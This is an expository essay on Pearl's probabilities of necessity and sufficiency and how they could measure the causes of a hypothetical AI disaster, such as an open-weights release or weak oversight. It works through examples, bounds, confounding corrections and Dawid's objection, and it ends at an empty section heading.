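# Probabilities of necessity and sufficiency as measures of what caused an AI disaster

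## The question and the three probabilities of causation

The probabilities of causation are three numbers that measure how far one event depended on another. The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave them their present definitions in *Probabilities of causation* (1999). The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that an outcome would not have occurred without a suspected cause, given that both occurred. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that the suspected cause would have produced the outcome, given that neither occurred. The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is the chance that the outcome would occur with the cause and would not occur without it. Epidemiologists use closely related measures to trace diseases to exposures. Courts have relied on PN in injury suits, and climate scientists use it, under another name, to assess how far human emissions caused a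 heat wave.

An AI disaster, meaning an event with many deaths or very large damage in which an AI system played a part, would raise a similar question. Suppose a company publishes a model's parameters so that anyone can download, run and modify it (an open-weights release), and a year later somebody uses the model in an attack. Or suppose a developer deploys an autonomous system with almost no outside testing or monitoring, and the system brings down a power grid. People will ask how far the release, or the weak oversight, caused the disaster.

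Asking what caused an AI disaster can mean two things. After the disaster, one can ask whether it would have happened without a particular factor. This question is about a single case, in which the factor is known to have been present and the disaster is known to have occurred. Before any disaster, one can ask how much the factor raises the risk, which is a question about a range of possible events. Statisticians call the first kind of question "causes of effects" and the second "effects of causes", terms that *Semiparametric Efficient Inference for the Probability of Necessary and Sufficient Causation* (2024) takes from earlier writers. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025) illustrates the second kind by asking what would happen to Alice if she took a certain drug. If Alice has already taken the drug and fallen ill, one can ask whether the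 drug made her ill, and the answer can be a firm yes even if the drug harms almost nobody.

### Counterfactuals, interventions and response types

Whether the disaster would have happened anyway is a question about a counterfactual, a course of events that differs from the actual one in some stated respect. David Hume defined causes this way in 1748. Nobody observes the counterfactual course of events, so Pearl writes down a causal model, with one equation for each mechanism and a set of background variables for everything the model leaves unexplained. Once the background variables are fixed, the equations determine what happens. To find out what would have happened without the factor, one deletes the equation that normally determines the factor, sets the factor to "absent", leaves all the other equations unchanged and solves the system again. Pearl calls this an intervention and writes it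 do(X = 0), where X stands for the factor.

Observing a condition is different from intervening to produce it. *Causal counterfactual theory for the attribution of weather and climate-related events* (Hannart, Pearl and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with a barometer. Seeing the needle fall is a reason to expect rain, but pushing it down by hand is not. Similarly, laboratories with weak oversight may have more accidents partly because they are also in a hurry. If so, the accident rate of strict laboratories does not show how often a hasty laboratory would have accidents if it became strict.

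X is 1 if the factor is present and 0 if it is absent, and Y is 1 if the disaster occurs and 0 if it does not. Each case has two potential outcomes. Y₁ is the value Y would take with the factor, and Y₀ is the value it would take without the factor. The risk of disaster is p1 = P(Y₁ = 1) with the factor and p0 = P(Y₀ = 1) without it.

"Without weak oversight" has no definite meaning until someone names the baseline, the specific alternative used for comparison. A ban on deployment would give a much lower p0 than compulsory testing by outsiders would. p1 and p0 must also be probabilities of the same disaster. Hannart and colleagues call the precise definition of the event crucial, and concede that climate researchers often choose it after the fact and rather arbitrarily.

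A case has two potential outcomes, each either a disaster or not, so it belongs to one of four response types. The last column of the table gives the numbers for the example below.

| Response type | With the factor | Without the factor | Worlds out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster either way | disaster | disaster | 4 |
| Disaster only with the factor | disaster | no disaster | 6 |
| Disaster only without the factor | no disaster | disaster | 0 |
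| Never a disaster | no disaster | no disaster | 90 |

Medical statisticians have blunter names for two of these. In *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) study lung cancer in workers exposed to both tobacco and asbestos. They call workers who would get cancer regardless of exposure "doomed" and those who would not get it either way "immune". A factor saves a case if the disaster would happen only without it. For instance, weak oversight would save a world in which an inspector's own test would otherwise set off the accident. Researchers often assume that no such cases exist, an assumption called monotonicity.

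We can observe only one of Y₁ and Y₀ in each case, so we can't tell which type a case is. If a world had weak oversight and a disaster, the disaster might have happened anyway, or the weak oversight might have made the difference. The answer to the after-the-event question is therefore a probability.

### The definitions and the identity that connects them

In symbols, the three probabilities are:

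PN = P(Y₀ = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1)

PS = P(Y₁ = 1 | X = 0, Y = 0)

PNS = P(Y₁ = 1, Y₀ = 0)

The bar means "given that". PN is the proportion of cases with both the factor and the disaster in which removing the factor would have averted the disaster. PS is the proportion of cases with neither the factor nor the disaster in which adding the factor would have caused the disaster. PNS has no condition, so it is the proportion of all cases in which the disaster would occur with the factor but not without it.

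Pearl writes x and y for the presence of the factor and the disaster, x′ and y′ for their absence, and proves that

PNS = P(x,y)·PN + P(x′,y′)·PS.

We can prove the identity by sorting cases of the type "disaster only with the factor" by whether the factor was present. If it was present, the disaster occurred, and the case belongs to the group that PN describes. If it was absent, no disaster occurred, and the case belongs to the group that PS describes. Every such case is in exactly one of these groups, so we can count them all by multiplying their proportion in each group by the group's size and adding the results. The identity holds for any causal model and does not require monotonicity. In general, though, none of the three probabilities determines the others, so we cannot calculate PN from PS alone.

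### A hundred worlds

Let the factor be weak oversight of some AI system, with strong oversight as the baseline. Suppose there are 100 equally likely sets of background conditions, and call each a world. In 4 worlds the disaster happens either way, in 6 it happens only under weak oversight, and in 90 it never happens. Suppose too that the strength of oversight is independent of the kind of world. Then the probability of disaster is 10% under weak oversight (p1, from the 4 worlds plus the 6) and 4% under strong oversight (p0).

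Suppose oversight was weak and the disaster happened. Pearl computes a counterfactual in three steps: abduction, action and deduction. Abduction means using the known facts to narrow down the background, which rules out the 90 worlds in which the disaster never happens and leaves 10. Action means setting oversight to strong. Deduction means working out what then happens in each remaining world. The disaster still happens in 4 of them but not in the other 6, so PN = 6/10 = 0.60.

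To calculate PS, we start with strong oversight and no disaster. These facts rule out the 4 worlds where the disaster happens either way, leaving 96. If oversight is set to weak, the disaster occurs in 6 of them, so PS = 6/96 = 0.0625. PNS counts the same 6 worlds out of all 100, so PNS = 6/100 = 0.06. If a coin toss decides whether oversight is weak, the identity also gives PNS = 0.05 × 0.60 + 0.48 × 0.0625 = 0.03 + 0.03 = 0.06.

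The same 6 worlds are in the numerator every time. Before the event, the chance that the quality of oversight would make the difference was 6%. After a disaster under weak oversight, it is 60%, only because we now know that this was not one of the 90 harmless worlds.

A PN of 0.60 means that strong oversight would have prevented the disaster in 6 of the 10 worlds that fit the facts, and that the disaster would have happened anyway in the other 4. It does not mean that weak oversight caused 60% of the disaster. The PNs of different factors are also not shares of a fixed total. Luo and colleagues point out that the PNs of two exposures can add up to well over 100%. In this example, PN also equals 1 − p0/p1, which climate scientists call the "fraction of attributable risk" (FAR). The two are equal here because the example has no confounding (worlds with weak and with strong oversight do not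 otherwise differ in how prone they are to the disaster) and no worlds in which weak oversight prevents the disaster.

Two further results of Pearl's show what PN and PS are each sensitive to. If the example also had an emergency shutdown that independently stopped half of all disasters at the last moment, the risks would fall to 5% and 2%. PN would still be 0.60, because any disaster that happened would be one the shutdown had failed to stop, but PS would fall to about 0.03. If the example instead had an unrelated cause, such as a hostile state, that brought about the same disaster in half of all worlds, the risks would be 55% and 52%. PS would still be 0.0625, but PN would fall to 3/55, or about 0.05, because most of the disasters would have come from the other cause anyway. In Pearl's terms, PS reflects whether a process can lead from the factor to the outcome, and PN reflects whether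 other processes that could have produced the outcome are absent.

Because disasters are rare, PN can be much larger than PS. If both risks in the example are divided by 1,000, PN remains 0.60 but PS drops to 0.00006. Pearl gives a similar case, with figures adapted from a study of children in southern Utah and the fallout from nuclear tests in Nevada. Of 69,160 children with high exposure, 30 died of leukaemia, against 16 of 59,026 with low exposure. Assuming that exposure never prevented leukaemia and that the two groups were otherwise alike, PN is about 0.375 and PS about 0.00016. The chance that a highly exposed child who died of leukaemia would have survived with low exposure was therefore more than one in three, but high exposure would have killed very few of the children who survived with low exposure. *Formalizing and falsifying causal pathways of rare events* (2026) makes the more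 general point that when a factor explains a rare event reasonably well, this is evidence that the factor was necessary, though PS can still be small.

Hannart and colleagues note that PN is more sensitive to p0 than to p1, while PS is more sensitive to p1. An estimate of PN after a disaster therefore depends most on p0, the risk in the counterfactual world, which is usually harder to estimate than p1.

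### The careless shot

Hannart and colleagues illustrate the gap between PN and PS with a shooting. A person fires a gun in a public place that seems empty, and the bullet injures someone a kilometre away. PN is very close to 1, because the victim would have been unhurt without the shot. PS is close to 0, because an unaimed shot almost never hits anyone at that distance. A court would probably convict the shooter despite the low PS.

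The story comes from Pearl, who used a shot from 1,000 metres to ask what makes a good explanation. If explanations rested on sufficiency alone, the shot would not explain the death, since shots from so far away nearly always miss. But oxygen would explain a house fire if necessity were enough, since there would have been no fire without it. He concludes that an explanation needs some balance of the two. Electricity and the existence of computers are like the oxygen, in that they have a PN of 1 for every AI disaster. This tells us nothing useful, because a high PN is interesting only for a factor that somebody could reasonably have left out.

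Pearl also gives an example in which the values are reversed. Two riflemen in a firing squad, both perfect shots, fire at a prisoner on their captain's signal. The first rifleman's shot has a PS of 1, because it would have killed the prisoner even if the court had stayed the execution. But its PN is 0, because the second rifleman would have killed the prisoner anyway, so it is hard to infer guilt directly from PN.

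Hannart and colleagues use the distinction to answer the climate scientist Kevin Trenberth, who argued in 2012 that nobody can ever say carbon dioxide emissions caused a particular weather event, because every such event has many causes. They reply that this standard is far too strict, since it requires a cause to be both necessary and sufficient. By that standard, the careless shooter did not cause the injury either. Somebody will surely make Trenberth's argument about an AI disaster, which will also have many causes, and others can give the same reply.

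### Judging after and planning before

Hannart and colleagues use the probability of necessity (PN) for the question a judge asks. A judge, a plaintiff and an insurance policyholder all want to know who is to blame for something that has already happened. Both the factor and the damage have occurred, and PN is conditional on both. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is conditional on neither having occurred, so it doesn't apply to the case in court. A shooter whose shot hit someone therefore cannot plead that such shots usually miss.

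On their account, the planner looks ahead and needs both PN and PS to assess a policy. The benefit of removing the factor depends on PN, because that benefit consists of disasters that would no longer happen. They use PS to assess the harm that leaving the factor in place would do.

In an earlier passage of the same paper, PS matters more than PN for policy. The apparent contradiction arises because the two passages label cause and effect differently. In the earlier passage, which is about gun control, a complete ban on sales would be sufficient to reduce accidental shootings but not necessary, since tight regulation might do as well, and it is sufficiency that guarantees the result. The cause there is the policy and the effect is the reduction in casualties, whereas in the climate example the cause is the emissions and the effect is the heat wave. PN and PS change places if the safeguard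 is counted as the cause and safety as the effect. In the hundred worlds, strong oversight would have averted 60% of the disasters that occur under weak oversight. That 60% is both the necessity of weak oversight for the disaster and the sufficiency of strong oversight for its absence. To avoid confusion, it is best always to take the hazard as the factor and the disaster as the outcome.

A recent application shows that this confusion is a real danger. *From Plausible to Causal* (Goyal, Chandrasekharan and colleagues, 2026) applies the division between judge and planner to online communities that researchers simulate with language models. It assigns PN to moderators who review an incident and PS to platform designers who choose a policy. In its hypothetical example, 30% of discussion threads escalate to severe harassment if nobody responds to the first uncivil message, and 8% do if an automated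 system responds. Taking the lack of a response as the candidate cause gives a PN of 0.73 and a PS of 0.24. But a designer who wants to know how often the automated response would prevent harassment in threads that would otherwise escalate needs the 0.73, which is the PN, the measure the paper assigns to moderators.

Many planning decisions can be made without PN or PS. To choose between weak and strong oversight, one needs the risk of disaster under each (10% and 4%), a rough idea of how bad the disaster would be, and the cost of strong oversight. Strong oversight lowers the risk by 6 percentage points, but PN doesn't show the size of this reduction. PN would still be 0.60 if both risks were a thousand times smaller, when the same expense might be hard to justify. PS is a safer guide because it is close to the risk difference whenever p0 is small and the factor never prevents a disaster.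 Here PS is 0.0625 and the risk difference is 0.06.

PS is most useful when the history of a particular case is informative about that case. Tian and Pearl (2000), in a follow-up also called *Probabilities of causation*, illustrate this with two invented patients. Mr. A chose to take a painkiller and died. Mr. B has the same disease, has never taken the drug, has survived so far and is wondering whether to start. From one set of made-up data, Tian and Pearl find a PN of 100% for Mr. A and a PS between 0.2% and 3.1% for Mr. B. In a randomised trial, 1.6% of the patients on the drug died, but Mr. B cannot assume that figure applies to him, because his survival without the drug is evidence about what sort of patient he is.

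The reasoning works only if the factors that protected Mr. B in the past will still be present tomorrow. Tian and Pearl acknowledge this assumption and consider it reasonable for a patient's genes and physical constitution, but less so for an economy, where outside shocks keep changing the conditions. AI policy seems much more like the economy. A company's three years without a disaster under strict oversight are weak evidence of how a much more capable system would behave next year under lax oversight. A planner in that position should probably trust fresh estimates of p1 and p0 more than a PS based on the past record.

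### If the outcome is partly a matter of chance

Everything so far assumes that once the background is fixed, the presence or absence of the factor determines the outcome. Pearl calls his models quasi-deterministic, with chance entering only through ignorance of prior conditions, and he doubts that dropping the assumption would bring much insight. He also shows that the probability of necessity (PN) has no unique value if the background fixes only a probability of the outcome.

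*Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Watson and Beckers, 2026) covers the case that Pearl set aside, in which the outcome can remain random even when every cause is known. Imagining the factor away then means drawing the outcome again, and the disaster occurs in the new draw with probability p0, regardless of what actually happened. If there are no hidden factors, PN = 1 − p0, PS = p1 and PNS = p1 × (1 − p0). For risks of 10% with the factor and 4% without it, PN is 0.96 instead of 0.60, PS is 0.10 and PNS is 0.096.

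For the same two risks, PN is 0.60 if the outcome was already determined and weak oversight never prevents a disaster, but 0.96 if the outcome was still a matter of chance. That is a large difference to depend on a question about the nature of chance. The higher figure is also odd because its formula does not include p1. A factor that raised the risk only from 4% to 4.1% would also get 0.96, and it would be strange to tell a court that such a factor was almost certainly necessary.

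An actual AI accident would probably involve both chance and factors fixed beforehand. A flaw in the code or an attacker's plan exists beforehand, while a language model usually picks its next word partly at random. Watson and Beckers also allow for hidden factors, which gives them ranges for PN and PS instead of single values. They prove that, without further assumptions, models with real chance and models without it permit exactly the same combinations of factor and potential outcomes. A range that rests on no extra assumptions is therefore valid under either kind of model, and only narrower answers depend on choosing between them.

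### History, and uses in AI so far

The measures began in epidemiology. Epidemiologists have long estimated the fraction of disease among exposed people that is attributable to the exposure, and a formula for the susceptibility of unexposed people, which equals PS under suitable assumptions, dates from 1958. In 1989 James Robins and Sander Greenland gave the name "probability of causation" to the chance that a sick, exposed person would have stayed well without the exposure. In 1999 Pearl put these quantities into one framework and stated the assumptions under which the familiar ratios measure them. Tian and Pearl worked out in 2000 what can still be known when those assumptions fail. Climate science took the attributable fraction from epidemiology, starting with a 2003 article by Myles Allen on liability for climate change and a 2004 study of the 2003 European heat wave. The climate researchers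 had no explicit definition of a cause until Hannart and colleagues supplied one in 2015 by linking FAR to PN. FAR is still in use. *Validity in machine learning for extreme event attribution* (2025) presents it alongside the risk ratio (p1 divided by p0) in a study of how far human emissions contribute to the extreme growth of fires.

Searches of the preprint server arXiv found no paper that applies PN or PS to an AI disaster, real or imagined. Work published elsewhere may do so.

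Researchers have also applied these measures to AI for purposes other than finding the causes of a disaster. *Does Reasoning Emerge?* (2024) uses PN and PS to test how well language models reason, and *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) uses them to build responsibility scores. In AI safety, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, use the same kind of causal model to work out what an observer can infer about an agent's decisions in new environments. They show that an observer cannot tell from behaviour alone how much harm the agent's internal model assigns to its decisions.

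*AUDITA* (2026) is closer in subject because it concerns harmful outcomes in systems of AI agents that send each other messages. Its method first discards every message whose effect never reached the outcome. It then counts a remaining message as a cause if changing that message would have prevented the outcome with certain other facts held fixed. This classifies each message as a cause or not, but doesn't give the probability that the harm would have happened anyway.

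Goyal and colleagues propose the most similar method, which would estimate PN and PS for simulated communities from paired runs with and without a factor. Unlike history, a simulation can start the same thread twice with one thing changed. They illustrate the proposal with an invented example and leave building the procedure to future research. They caution that the resulting numbers hold only inside the simulator until someone shows that its p1 and p0 are close to the rates in real communities.

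## What must be assumed before two rates give a probability of necessity

In the example of the hundred worlds, the probability of necessity (PN) equalled 1 − p0/p1 because there was no confounding and weak oversight never prevented the disaster. Investigators of a real disaster cannot count worlds. At best they have two rates, one for cases with the factor and one for cases without it, and they must assume that both conditions hold to get a single PN from those rates. If either assumption is false, the true PN can be several times larger or smaller than the formula gives.

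### Deriving the three formulas

Let a be the share of cases that end in disaster either way, b the share that do so only with the factor, c the share that do so only without it, and d the share that never do. If every case had the factor, the disasters would be a and b. If no case had it, they would be a and c. So

p1 = a + b

p0 = a + c

and therefore p1 − p0 = b − c. The risk difference is the share of cases that the factor harms minus the share that it saves.

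We have two equations, plus the fact that the four shares add up to 1, and four unknowns. Monotonicity supplies the missing equation, c = 0. Then a = p0, b = p1 − p0 and d = 1 − p1. PNS is simply b, so

PNS = p1 − p0.

PN and PS also require no confounding, because each of them describes only some of the cases. PN is about cases that had the factor. Without confounding, the four types are as common among those cases as among all cases, so a share a + b of them end in disaster, and removing the factor would have averted b:

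PN = b/(a + b) = (p1 − p0)/p1 = 1 − p0/p1.

PS is about cases that had neither the factor nor a disaster, which leaves b and d. Adding the factor would produce a disaster in b:

PS = b/(b + d) = (p1 − p0)/(1 − p0).

Epidemiologists often call 1 − p0/p1 the "attributable fraction", which Tian and Pearl describe as a misnomer. The expression only compares two rates. It measures attribution only when combined with the causal assumptions, which writers on attribution rarely state.

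### If the factor can also prevent disasters

Monotonicity is often doubtful for AI. Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a model that is good at finding software flaws. Some attackers will use it, but a hospital's security staff might also use it to find and repair a flaw that an attacker with some other tool would have exploited. In that case, the disaster would happen only without the release. Strong oversight might occasionally do harm too, for instance if a long review keeps an older, less safe system in service.

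Without monotonicity, c is unknown and b = p1 − p0 + c. We can still put limits on b. It cannot be negative or smaller than p1 − p0. It cannot exceed p1, because all these cases are disasters with the factor, and it cannot exceed 1 − p0, because none of them is a disaster without it. If there is no confounding, dividing by p1 gives

max(0, p1 − p0)/p1 ≤ PN ≤ min(p1, 1 − p0)/p1.

Tian and Pearl prove that nobody can tighten these limits without further assumptions or data. For risks of 10% and 4%, PN can be anywhere from 0.60 to 1. Here are three sets of 100 worlds that all have those risks.

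| | No prevention | Some prevention | Most prevention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster either way | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Disaster only with the factor | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Disaster only without the factor | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Never a disaster | 90 | 88 | 86 |
| Risk with the factor (p1) | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Risk without the factor (p0) | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| PN | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Measuring the two risks more precisely would not help to tell these apart.

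So if monotonicity is the only assumption that fails, 1 − p0/p1 is a lower bound on PN. If the release prevented 2 disasters per 100 worlds and the risk still rose from 4% to 10%, it must have caused 8. With both risks fixed, the more disasters the release prevented, the more likely it is that a disaster which did happen would not have happened without it. A developer who defends the release by pointing to the attacks it prevented therefore implies a higher PN. A planner should count the prevented disasters in the release's favour, but the net increase of 6 already includes them.

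The upper limit on PN is 1 whenever p1 and p0 add up to no more than 100%, which is true of any rare disaster, so two rates alone can never show that a factor was probably unnecessary for such a disaster. Even if the risk is 4% both with and without a release, PN could be anything from 0 to 1, because the release might prevent as many disasters as it causes. Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, make the same point about the courts' rule of thumb that a factor must at least double the risk. If a factor more than doubles the risk, that shows PN is above 0.5, but a smaller increase does not show that PN is below 0.5.

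PS is much less affected. In the table it ranges only from 0.0625 to about 0.104, because it cannot exceed p1/(1 − p0).

### Confounding and how to correct for it

So far p1 has been the risk of disaster if every case were given the factor, and p0 the risk if the factor were removed from every case. Observed rates can differ from these risks. Let r1 be the observed rate of disaster among cases that had the factor, and r0 the observed rate among cases that did not.

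In a hypothetical set of 1,000 AI deployments, half are under weak oversight and half under strong. Serious incidents, which are more common than disasters, occur in 10% of the weakly overseen deployments and 8% of the strongly overseen ones. The naive fraction of attributable risk (FAR) is 1 − 8/10 = 0.2, which suggests that strong oversight would have prevented few of the incidents under weak oversight. But suppose regulators had put the most dangerous deployments under strong oversight, and that strong oversight of all 1,000 would bring the incident rate to 5%.

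There were 50 incidents under weak oversight and 40 under strong oversight. If every deployment had strong oversight, there would be 50 in total. The half that already had it would still have 40, so the other half would have 10 instead of 50. Strong oversight would therefore have prevented 40 of those 50 incidents, and PN is 0.8, four times the naive figure.

Tian and Pearl derive the general formula for a factor that never prevents disasters. With r for the overall observed rate and s for the share of cases that had the factor,

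PN = (r − p0)/(s × r1).

In the example this is (0.09 − 0.05)/(0.5 × 0.10) = 0.8. They also write it as the naive figure plus a correction:

PN = (1 − r0/r1) + (r0 − p0)/(s × r1) = 0.2 + 0.6.

The correction can also be negative. Suppose laboratories with weak oversight are also the hastiest. Incidents occur in 10% of their deployments and 4% of the others, but with strong oversight everywhere the rate would be 6% rather than 4%, because haste is dangerous under any oversight. If half the deployments have weak oversight, the naive figure is 0.6 and the corrected PN is (0.07 − 0.06)/0.05 = 0.2. In these two examples r0 differs from p0 by only two or three percentage points, but the effect on PN is large because the correction divides that difference by the share of all cases that had both the factor and the disaster, which is small when disasters are rare.

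The corrected formula needs two kinds of information. Observation of what happened gives r, r1 and s, but p0 usually has to come from a trial that assigns the factor at random. Tian and Pearl list what each kind of data reveals about PN under each set of assumptions:

| Assumptions | Trial only | Observation only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No confounding and monotonicity | 1 − p0/p1 | 1 − p0/p1 | 1 − p0/p1 |
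| No confounding | a range | a range | a range |
| Monotonicity | nothing | nothing | the corrected formula |
| Neither | nothing | nothing | a range |

The third row is probably the most relevant to AI. If there may be confounding, a trial alone gives no information about PN, however large it is, because it does not show how the cases that actually had the factor differ from the rest.

With both kinds of data and neither assumption, the corrected formula gives the lower limit of PN. In the first example, PN is between 0.8 and 1. The same data also allow a partial test of monotonicity. If the factor never prevents disasters, adding it to every case can't lower the disaster rate and removing it from every case can't raise it, so the overall observed rate must lie between p0 and p1. A rate within those limits doesn't prove monotonicity, but a rate outside them means that either the factor sometimes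 prevents disasters or the trial and the observations come from different populations.

### The drug lawsuit

Tian and Pearl use an invented lawsuit to show how far a trial alone can mislead. The suit concerns a patient, Mr. A, who died after choosing to take a painkiller. The manufacturer cites a trial in which 16 of every 1,000 patients given the drug died, compared with 14 of every 1,000 not given it. The naive formula gives a PN of (0.016 − 0.014)/0.016 = 0.125. The plaintiff replies that the trial describes patients in general, while Mr. A chose the drug himself and died. Among patients free to choose, 2 of every 1,000 who took the drug died, compared with 28 of every 1,000 who did not.

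Combined with the trial, those figures count against the manufacturer, although on their own they seem to favour it, since people who took the drug died far less often. Tian and Pearl assume that half the patients chose the drug. Deaths among those who declined it then amount to 14 per 1,000 of all patients. In the trial, the death rate without the drug was also 14 per 1,000. If nobody took the drug, the patients who had declined it would therefore account for every death, so every patient who chose the drug and died would have lived without it. The formula gives (0.015 − 0.014)/0.001 = 1. Since this is a lower limit even without monotonicity, PN is exactly 1. These figures arise because terminally ill patients avoided the drug.

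Tian and Pearl admit that they contrived the numbers and that the certainty holds only "barring sample errors". If the trial's death rate without the drug were 14.5 per 1,000, the lower limit of PN would fall to 0.5, and at 15 it would be 0. In a trial with 1,000 patients in each group, chance alone would often shift the rate by three or four per 1,000, so only a very large trial could support the plaintiff's case. For serious AI accidents, the corresponding numbers will be far smaller.

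As in the lawsuit, a developer's choice of oversight is evidence about how safe its system was. A developer may have chosen weak oversight because its system was safer than most. If the system then failed, the weak oversight is more likely to explain the failure than one would infer from the average effect of oversight.

### Narrowing the range

A range of 0.60 to 1 for PN may be too wide for an inquiry, so statisticians have looked for information that lets them narrow it without assuming monotonicity.

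Combining trial data with observational data sometimes narrows the bounds on these probabilities a great deal. Li and Pearl (2022), in *Probabilities of Causation: Role of Observational Data*, invent a vaccine trial in which 53% of vaccinated people and 48% of unvaccinated people escape infection. The trial alone puts PNS, the share of people who would stay well only if vaccinated, between 0.05 and 0.52. Adding observations of 1,500 people who chose for themselves whether to be vaccinated narrows the range to between 0.33 and 0.41. Li and Pearl conclude that the vaccine is effective, because at least 33% of people benefit.

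That conclusion is too generous, because the vaccine raises the share of people who stay well by only 5 percentage points. If it saves at least 33%, it must also harm at least 28% who would have stayed well without it. Likewise, an AI safeguard can have a large PNS and still cause almost as many disasters as it prevents.

Li and Pearl also calculate how much observational data would narrow the range for PNS, on average, if every possible overall rate is equally likely. The range narrows most when both risks are near 50%. For risks of 10% and 4%, the range without observational data is 0.06 to 0.10. By their formula, adding the data would raise the lower limit by about 0.011 and reduce the upper limit by about 0.002, on average.

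Background facts about each case can also narrow the range. Kuroki and Cai (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, split the cases into groups by some recorded characteristic, calculate the limits within each group and average them with suitable weights. The resulting range is never wider than the original. The characteristic can be a confounder, something that affects only the outcome, or an intermediate step between the factor and the outcome.

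Suppose the factor is an open-weights release, the risk of disaster is again 10% with the release and 4% without it, and there is no confounding. In half the worlds, the software under attack has an active maintenance team that uses the model to find flaws, and the risk is 0% with the release and 6% without it. In the other half, nobody maintains the software, and the risk is 20% with the release and 2% without it. Every disaster after a release therefore happens in the unmaintained half, where PN is at least 1 − 2/20 = 0.9. Knowing about maintenance narrows the range for PN from 0.60–1 to 0.90–1.

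Lowering the upper limit is harder. It falls below 1 only if p1 and p0 add up to more than 100% in some group, so investigators would have to find circumstances in which the disaster was likely even without the release. For example, captured documents might show that a hostile state had its own equivalent tool and had already prepared an attack. If the risk in such cases is 95% with the release and 90% without it, PN is at most 0.10/0.95, or about 0.11. Such evidence about the particular case could show that a release probably wasn't necessary for the disaster, which overall rates for a rare disaster could never show.

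Using more background facts can make an estimate less precise. Kuroki and Cai simulated studies in which adjusting for either of two characteristics was enough to remove confounding. One characteristic was closely tied to the exposure, and the other directly affected the outcome. In one setting with 500 cases, the estimate of PN had a variance of 0.0087 when it used only the characteristic that affects the outcome and 0.0168 when it used both. For these estimates, Kuroki and Cai assumed that the exposure never prevents the outcome.

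Partial knowledge of the causal structure can narrow the range further. Xie and Li (2026), in *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams*, extend the method that Tian and Pearl used. That method treats the share of each possible combination of response type and background as an unknown, then computes the smallest and largest PNS consistent with the data. Xie and Li add what is known about the causal structure as further constraints. For instance, investigators might know that weak oversight leads to disaster only by letting a flaw go undetected, without knowing everything that makes flaws likely.

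They tested this on 1,000 randomly generated populations for each set-up. With one background characteristic, the average width of the range for PNS fell from 0.21 to 0.16. With six, it fell from 0.40 to 0.32, and using only the best single characteristic gave nearly the same result, 0.32 to 0.33. In a set-up with one confounder and one intermediate step, the width fell from 0.28 to 0.24 when the calculation used the confounder and to 0.23 when it used both. The ranges became about a fifth narrower, which is useful but leaves most of the uncertainty. Adding the intermediate step also makes the search harder, and Xie and Li warn that it may get stuck at a local optimum. It could then report a range that is too narrow.

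An independence assumption narrows PN the most, to a single value. In *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks*, Galhotra and Halpern (2024) assume that once every direct cause of the outcome is fixed, what happens with the factor carries no information about what would happen without it. PN is then the chance that no disaster would occur without the factor, averaged over the possible background conditions, with each weighted by its probability given that the disaster occurred. If the factor is the only direct cause, PN is 1 − p0, which is also Watson and Beckers's formula for outcomes left to chance.

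PN depends heavily on whether every cause has been recorded. Suppose 20 of the 100 worlds are dangerous, with a 50% risk under weak oversight and 20% under strong, and the other 80 carry no risk. The overall risks are again 10% and 4%. After a disaster under weak oversight, we know the world was dangerous, so PN is 1 − 0.20 = 0.80. Someone who had not recorded which worlds were dangerous would get 1 − 0.04 = 0.96. If the background completely determined the outcome, and weak oversight never prevented a disaster, PN would be 0.60.

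Galhotra and Halpern think the assumption is reasonable if investigators can observe all the direct causes, which they say is true in many realistic circumstances. Investigators seem unlikely to be able to observe them all in a disaster that involves attackers, operators and a power grid.

### Dawid's objection

In the drug lawsuit, the manufacturer also argues that speculation about whether patients would have died without the drug is "purely metaphysical". The statistician Philip Dawid made a serious version of that argument in 2000. Nobody can observe the same case both with and without the factor, so no data can show how the two outcomes are connected. Many statisticians start from a table of both outcomes for every case. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) reports that Dawid dismissed this table as a "metaphysical array". *Causal Structure Learning* (2017) also accepts that claims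 about the connection cannot be tested, even in principle, and uses methods that do not need them.

The usual reply, given in *A First Course in Causal Inference*, is that Dawid is right about the connection between the two outcomes but wrong about each outcome taken separately. A trial can refute the claim that p0 is 4%, but no trial could refute the claim that the factor prevents a disaster in 2 worlds out of 100, as long as the two risks stay the same. The objection therefore doesn't apply to a planner's comparison of p1 with p0. It does apply to PN, because PN was 0.60, 0.80 or 1 in the three sets of worlds depending on how many were worlds where the factor prevents a disaster, and nobody can check that number.

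Data can still exclude some values of PN. If the risks are 10% and 4% and there is no confounding, a PN of 0.3 is impossible, and in the lawsuit the data allow only one value. Tian and Pearl in effect answer the manufacturer that a claim about what would have happened can have testable limits even if nobody can test the claim itself. This seems right, and it is a good reason to report PN as a range unless there is a definite argument for monotonicity.

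Dawid's later work comes close to this position. Dawid and Musio argue that counterfactuals are needed to ask what caused a known outcome, but not to predict the effects of an action. They report the probability of causation as an "interval of ambiguity", with the same limits as above. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), he says he is annoyed that he has not been able to escape counterfactuals.

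He still sees ambiguities that no interval captures, such as the choice of baseline. Dawid and Musio discuss a woman who developed diabetes after taking 80 mg of a cholesterol drug daily for three years, and note that the baseline could be a 40 mg dose or two years of treatment. Even with the baseline fixed, someone must decide what else stays the same. American states sued tobacco companies for the extra health costs caused by hiding the dangers of smoking. But if the companies had disclosed the dangers, smokers would have quit and lived longer, and might have cost the health services more. The states' claim seems to require imagining that people lived just as long but in better health. Dawid and Musio call such choices a matter of imagination rather than science.

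An AI inquiry would face similar choices. If a company had withheld a model's weights, a competitor might have released its own sooner. The answer could depend on whether the inquiry holds the competitor's timetable fixed, and it can't settle that choice from the rates. It can only state its choice and show how PN changes under the alternatives.

### Counterfactuals in a chancy world

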